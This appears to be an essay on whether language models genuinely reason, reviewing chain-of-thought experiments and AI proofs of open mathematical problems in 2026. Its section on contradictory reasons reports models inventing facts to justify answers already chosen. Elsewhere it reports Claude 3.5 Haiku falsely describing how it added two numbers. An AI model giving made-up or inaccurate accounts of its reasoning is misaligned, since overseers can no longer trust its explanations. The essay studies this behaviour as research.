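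The remaining steps mattered a good deal. When the researchers deleted the half of Nemotron's steps with the lowest scores, it kept most of its accuracy, but deleting the steps with the highest scores quickly made it worse. They also trained a smaller model on 300 shortened chains. It then used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, with no loss of accuracy. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a third.)

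A step with a low score may still have been useful when the model wrote it. Someone who gets out of a maze on the third route they try can cross out the first two afterwards, and the third still works, but they may have found it only because the others failed. Deleting steps from a finished chain shows which steps the answer depends on once the model has found an approach, but not which steps the model needed to find it, which matters more for ad hoc reasoning.

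Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped a model after each step, let it continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one step of a geometry problem, the model suggested checking the set-up for an error, which changed nothing. In a later step, worded much the same, it suggested that the error was in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did much worse than they could have.

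On the hardest competition problems, nearly every chain of thought contained at least one step that changed the odds by more than ten percentage points. Fewer chains did on easier problems, as one would expect if models need their written reasoning mainly when they have no ready method for solving the problem.

This measure can also miss lines that the model needs. A model that never makes mistakes in long multiplication is equally likely to succeed before and after every line, so no line counts as important, even though the model may need them all. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models with extended reasoning, improved mostly because their chance of success was high from the first step. They infer that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the model could still write out a full solution in each of the 50 continuations, so the result shows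 that it reliably reaches the answer, and it may still need the writing to do so.

### Cutting the reasoning short

To see what a model can do without the writing, one has to take it away. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off chains of thought at various points and asked for an immediate answer. They used three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and problems in 11 languages. A correct answer counted for less if the correct answers at that point usually had the solution already visible in the text. With r as the share of the text the model could see, the score for latent reasoning is

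score = ∫ accuracy(r) × (1 − share of correct answers already visible at r) dr

taken from no text to the full text. The largest model scored 0.53 on school mathematics in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On AIME, a much harder competition for school students, it scored 0.06 and 0.00. So the model could often answer easy problems before it had finished writing, but hardly ever the hard ones.

The score probably overstates how much reasoning the model did without writing it down. If the chain of thought has already reached 42 and only 7 remains to be added, a model that answers 49 gets credit for latent reasoning, although the text contains nearly all the work. Tests with no written reasoning avoid this problem, and in those the model solved about 20% of school mathematics problems on the first try in several widely used languages.

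Those answers could come from memory, since the problems have been public for years. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model could solve without writing any reasoning and changed one number in each, which changed the answer about 90% of the time. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the altered problems within ten tries, and to 20% when it could write new reasoning. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the model solved 81% without written reasoning and 99% with it.

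Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recomputed their answers. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they counted how often a model gave the old answer, not how often it gave the new correct one. A model that guessed at random would also rarely give the old answer. The test still shows that recall can't explain all the early successes, and that written reasoning made the model less likely to give a remembered answer.

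Another model in the study, trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its text and then continued with long reflections. That later text can't have produced the answer, though it might have caught a mistake if there had been one.

### Reasons that contradict each other

Sometimes a model's answer appears to determine its written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. They gave each model 7,400 pairs and had it answer every question ten times, with no hints or tricks in the prompt. They counted a pair as unfaithful if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same, whether "yes" or "no", and the model generally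 leaned towards that answer on questions of that type.

By this standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro was unfaithful on 19.6% of pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 16.3% and DeepSeek-R1 on 5.3%. With a short period of extended reasoning, Claude's figure dropped to 3.2%. Allowing Claude far more reasoning raised the figure again, partly because the longer reasoning contained made-up reasons where the shorter reasoning had contained an admission of ignorance.

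Claude with extended reasoning was asked to compare the release dates of two films. It answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 to one question and 23 times out of 25 to the reverse question, giving one film different dates to fit. If the model had settled on "yes" and then chosen a date to support it, the date was not its reason for the answer. The case is a clear failure in the normative sense.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which date the model recalls, and the model might then base its answer on that date. In that case the model would be unreliable about films, but its answer would still rest on the reasons it gives. They think this is less likely, partly because they could to some extent detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" in the model's internal activity before it started writing. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations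 by inserting a date into the model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes with it.

The rates also combine different faults. In a sample of the unfaithful pairs that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 had usually changed the facts from one response to the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had mostly given the same reasoning both times and then failed to reverse its "yes" or "no", so the reasoning could be sound even though the answer did not follow from it. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

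### Jogging the memory or working it out

Kambhampati compares a model's written reasoning to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. He told Quanta Magazine that almost any words will do if they bring up something useful, although words related to the problem may work better. In their paper *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe the text as an addition to the prompt. They say training finds additions that make a correct answer more likely, and that these can be meaningless to a reader, though they don't claim that the text is always meaningless.

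Kambhampati also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because he thinks this is much harder than guessing the answer. He may be right for many questions, but in the five-object puzzle guessing is harder, since writing the next row takes one simple step and guessing the last row requires all of them.

OpenAI released a summary of its model's chain of thought with one of its proofs, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, though Bubeck, who holds that the model reasons as a human would, told Quanta that anyone can look at the chain of thought. Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning either, so outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the strongest systems.

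The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher alters a long chain of thought. Suppose the researcher changes an intermediate result from 42 to 52, and the remaining step is to add 7. A model that reasons from its text should answer 59 or correct the error. If the text only helps it recall an answer, the model should either give the recalled answer or become less accurate without favoring 59 or any other wrong answer. If Kambhampati is right, text of a familiar form should help even when its content is wrong, and success should depend mostly on how many similar solutions were in the training data. If Bubeck is right, other text should become a worse substitute for the correct steps as problems get longer.

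The swapped maze records fit Kambhampati's view better. The failure of swapped solutions on longer mathematics problems and the near absence of early answers on AIME fit Bubeck's. Nadgir and colleagues' equation solver also seems to have used its written steps, since it did much worse when the researchers interfered with them. Kambhampati could reply that a harder problem needs a more specific reminder. But if the reminder has to contain the correct intermediate results in a usable order, retrieving the answer differs little from working it out.

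Unfaithful explanations are weaker evidence against Bubeck's view than they seem, because people give them too. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and note that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. A model could therefore reason much as a person does and still produce an inaccurate explanation of its reasoning.

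When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it said it had carried a 1. That explanation was false, but the model had still reached 95 by combining two partial results, an estimate of the sum and a separately calculated last digit. A network that writes the order of five objects after every swap describes its work accurately, because it needs each order to produce the next. Yet it could look up every order in a table of 1,200 entries, following a routine it had learned in training, without ever having to work out what to do next.

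## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

Most of the difficulty in an open mathematical problem is working out what to do next. A model has no stored proof to recall, and a long argument fails if one essential step is wrong. Many AI proofs are now also written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. AI proofs of open problems are the strongest test so far of ad hoc reasoning by finished models, and they bear mainly on the generalisation sense of the question.

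### Results from 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model solved this one without human help.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns tasks such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that probably have no fast method. Programs therefore use approximations. The conjecture implies that, for many such tasks, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is NP-hard too. The complexity theorist Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse*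 (2026) that the proof has a Lean version.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out, and it had been open since 1859. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes running the proof's 17 million lines of Lean through two independently written checkers, which found no errors.

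Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 30 rows, each formula has about 2.7 × 10³² products, but a well-known shortcut computes the determinant in some tens of thousands of operations. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had listed much weaker limits of the same sort.

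*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were settled in the six months to early December, more than were settled from 1992 to 2025.

### Pairs of points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs in many directions. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid of points with whole-number coordinates has 16 steps of length √65. If we shrink a large grid until √65 becomes one unit, nearly every point has 16 neighbours one unit away, which makes about 8n pairs.

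The 16 steps come from factorisation. We can write a step of a across and b up as a + bi, where i² = −1. Then 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, and multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i. Each further prime that splits this way doubles the number of steps but makes them longer, so the grid needs many more points. Erdős's method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, with an exponent that falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

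Nine mathematicians checked the proof and simplified it. The version in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, goes roughly like this:

1. *Choose the number systems.* Replace the numbers a + bi with a series of larger systems called number fields, whose size, f, grows without limit. Each field offers f ways of placing its numbers in the plane. A quantity r, which measures how spread out the field's numbers are, must stay below a fixed limit throughout the series.
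2. *Split one prime.* Choose the fields so that the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Taking k factors from each pair, in any mixture of the two, gives (k + 1)^f combinations.
3. *Turn combinations into numbers.* Most combinations don't correspond to a number in the field. But they fall into at most r^(2f) classes, and the ratio of any two in the same class does correspond to one. The fullest class must contain at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f combinations.
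4. *Make unit steps.* Dividing a number by its mirror image always gives a number at distance 1 from zero. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, and 3² + 4² = 5². In the chosen fields, such a number is at distance 1 in all f placements.
5. *Choose the points.* Take the numbers with a certain fixed denominator that lie within a fixed distance of a centre in every placement, and draw them using one placement. A unit step from any point not too near the edge leads to another point in the set.
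6. *Count.* If k + 1 is greater than 18r³/π, the number of pairs grows faster with f than the number of points does. For example, if there were at most 100^f points and at least 110^f pairs, the exponent would be at least log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, for every f.

The count works only because r stays bounded. If r grew with f, no fixed k would be large enough, so the denominator in the fifth step would change. The argument therefore depends on whether a suitable series of fields exists. A theorem Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 guarantees one if a certain group with d generators needs at most d²/4 relations. In Alon and colleagues' example, d is 5 and the group needs at most 6 relations, just under the limit of 6.25.

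The model's own version used several primes and took one factor from each pair. The simplified version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them.

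Most parts of the proof were already known. Number theorists had the 1964 theorem and ways to make chosen primes split throughout a series of fields, and they had used a sorting argument like the one in the third step. Others had used such series to construct codes and pack spheres. The new idea was to let the fields grow while holding the prime and the distance limit fixed.

Sawin explains why people might not try this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one field and let the distance limit grow, but every field then gives the same bound as the grid, so nothing suggests that changing fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He thought of using growing fields, but found them daunting to work with. A solver guided only by which approaches had seemed promising before would probably not have pursued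 them either.

The abridged chain of thought that OpenAI released gives some idea of how the model got past this point. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample, went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. If the text reflects what the model did, the model tried and abandoned approaches. The argument that every step is a recognition did not explain that behavior.

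### Are counterexamples easier?

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, misheard the news and spent an evening thinking the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He did not say that this had happened.

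In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved by then had been solved by finding counterexamples. He added that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. One could call this a counterexample to the claim that, however far we go, some larger odd number is not such a sum. But nobody would, because Vinogradov had to prove something about every large odd number rather than find a special one.

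Later results don't fit the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Unique Games Conjecture, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis all needed proofs.

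Even for the unit distance problem, "trying lots of things" can only mean trying ideas. With the constants in Alon and colleagues' version, the number of points in the smallest set has more than a billion billion digits. No computer could list the points and measure the distances, so only a proof can show that the set works. People also find counterexamples by trying ideas, and we don't take that as a sign that they weren't reasoning.

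### Known methods in a new order

A more serious deflating explanation is that the models recombine methods from their training data. This fits the unit distance proof well. A column from the Mathematical Association of America says that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, and that it added the assumption that Erdős was wrong and the willingness to put in the effort. The column also says that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

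The Unique Games proof is harder to explain this way. Proofs in this area often use codes, which are ways of writing information so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few places. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, texted her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that this was neither of the two codes she might have expected. She was giving her first impressions on the evening of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. The proofs also varied greatly in originality. Another October paper proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function can equal zero. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

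Mathematicians reuse and recombine methods too, so doing this does not rule out reasoning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. One trick from his own papers, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called those solutions "deeply creative".

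Gowers suggests a way to measure how much a new combination demands. Suppose an expert is stuck, and we give the shortest series of hints that would let the expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the rest of the work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

difficulty = 2^k + t

because without the hints the expert could try all 2^k possible series. Ten bits allow about a thousand series, and forty allow about a trillion. Surprising hints should count for more. "Look for a counterexample" chooses between only two options, but if experts give the conjecture a 1 in 20 chance of being false, the hint is worth about 4.3 bits.

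Gowers thinks that a few fairly general hints would have taken an expert a long way towards the unit distance proof. One is to look for a counterexample, and another, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing size while keeping the prime factors small. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof of a related conjecture would have needed many more hints. He expects any advantage that mathematicians still have to be "quantitative rather than qualitative". On his measure, a routine exercise needs almost no hints and a great discovery needs many, and no obvious point between them separates recombination from reasoning.

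### The number of attempts

OpenAI's models also fail often. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, after the August results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success. In October the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not revealed how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%, counting partial solutions. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

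This is a good reason not to infer from the successes that a model will solve any particular problem, but it doesn't explain the successes. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, each with only three plausible options, and only one sequence works. Choosing at random would find it about once in 7 × 10²³ attempts, so 4,000 attempts would almost certainly fail. Something has to guide the choice at nearly every step. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took a ChatGPT Pro model about three hours of ordinary computing time on average, which also makes blind search unlikely.

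Which problems appear on the list could still depend on how many were tried. If a model is good at only certain sorts of problem, trying thousands will turn those up. This is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

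Mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try, and journals don't publish the failures. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, thinks a group with the same expertise would have found the unit distance counterexample if it had spent as long looking as it spent studying the AI's solution. But without that solution, nobody had a reason to bring the group together.

### Help from checkers and people

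A language model can use a proof checker to find invalid steps, but not to choose which step to try next. This still helps considerably, because a model that can test its own work needs less ability to judge it, and Harth argued that language models lack this ability. Success with a checker is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than success without one. The unit distance model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language, which people then checked, and only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean version.

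People helped more with some proofs than with others. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous result, is not the best evidence of what a model can do alone, because it was a joint effort. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion towards the end of the argument.

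Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems, counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It left out a solution whose authors said they could hardly separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The rule is sensible for giving credit, but it doesn't test whether the model reasoned. When two mathematicians can't say which of them had an idea, we don't conclude that neither was reasoning, and the same applies to a mathematician and a model.

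### A proof that nobody understands

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to calling such results proofs in the full sense. For most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then follow the proof and see for themselves that the theorem holds. But a formal proof can pass a mechanical check even if nobody understands it.

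The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this description. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, which derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright.

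This objection concerns the normative sense of the question and barely affects the others. A mathematician who solved a famous problem but left notes that nobody could read would have contributed less to mathematics, but would still have reasoned. The objection also doesn't apply to every AI proof. Alon and colleagues present the unit distance argument in a few pages, and Shankar called it a very "human" proof.

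In a Lean proof, conclusions depend on their grounds more strictly than in any person's reasoning. Every dependence is explicit, and if someone deletes a lemma, the checker rejects everything that relied on it. But this is a property of the text and the checker, and it doesn't show that the model accepted a conclusion because of its grounds, or could identify which of a million lines contains the main idea. Anyone who thinks that reasoning requires this kind of understanding can accept that the theorem is true and still doubt that the model reasoned its way to it.

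### Work that is hard to check

OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear test of reasoning because its problems are precise and its proofs can be checked. Most of the work people expect AGI to do is neither precisely defined nor checkable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

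The Unique Games proof in the October papers is a small example of this gap. It passed its Lean check, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. The paper mentioned earlier work without explaining why it applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether an explanation is clear. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers would produce this pattern of strong skills where a program can mark the result and weaker ones elsewhere.

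Mathematics includes open-ended work. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to come up with good conjectures. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon become very good at asking interesting questions and building theories, but the problems AI has solved are not evidence of those abilities.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that one "can definitely test", including improving AI. This would cover much outside mathematics, since tasks can be checkable to different degrees. A drug trial, for example, gives a definite result, but only after years.

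The gap could have two causes. Models may be able to reason about open-ended questions but have too little training on them, because good feedback is slow and expensive to get. If so, better ways of grading such work should narrow the gap, and the difference would be one of degree. Alternatively, judging one's own work without an outside check may be a separate ability that this kind of training doesn't produce. In that case, models would keep proving theorems, but more graded practice would do little to improve their choice of questions.
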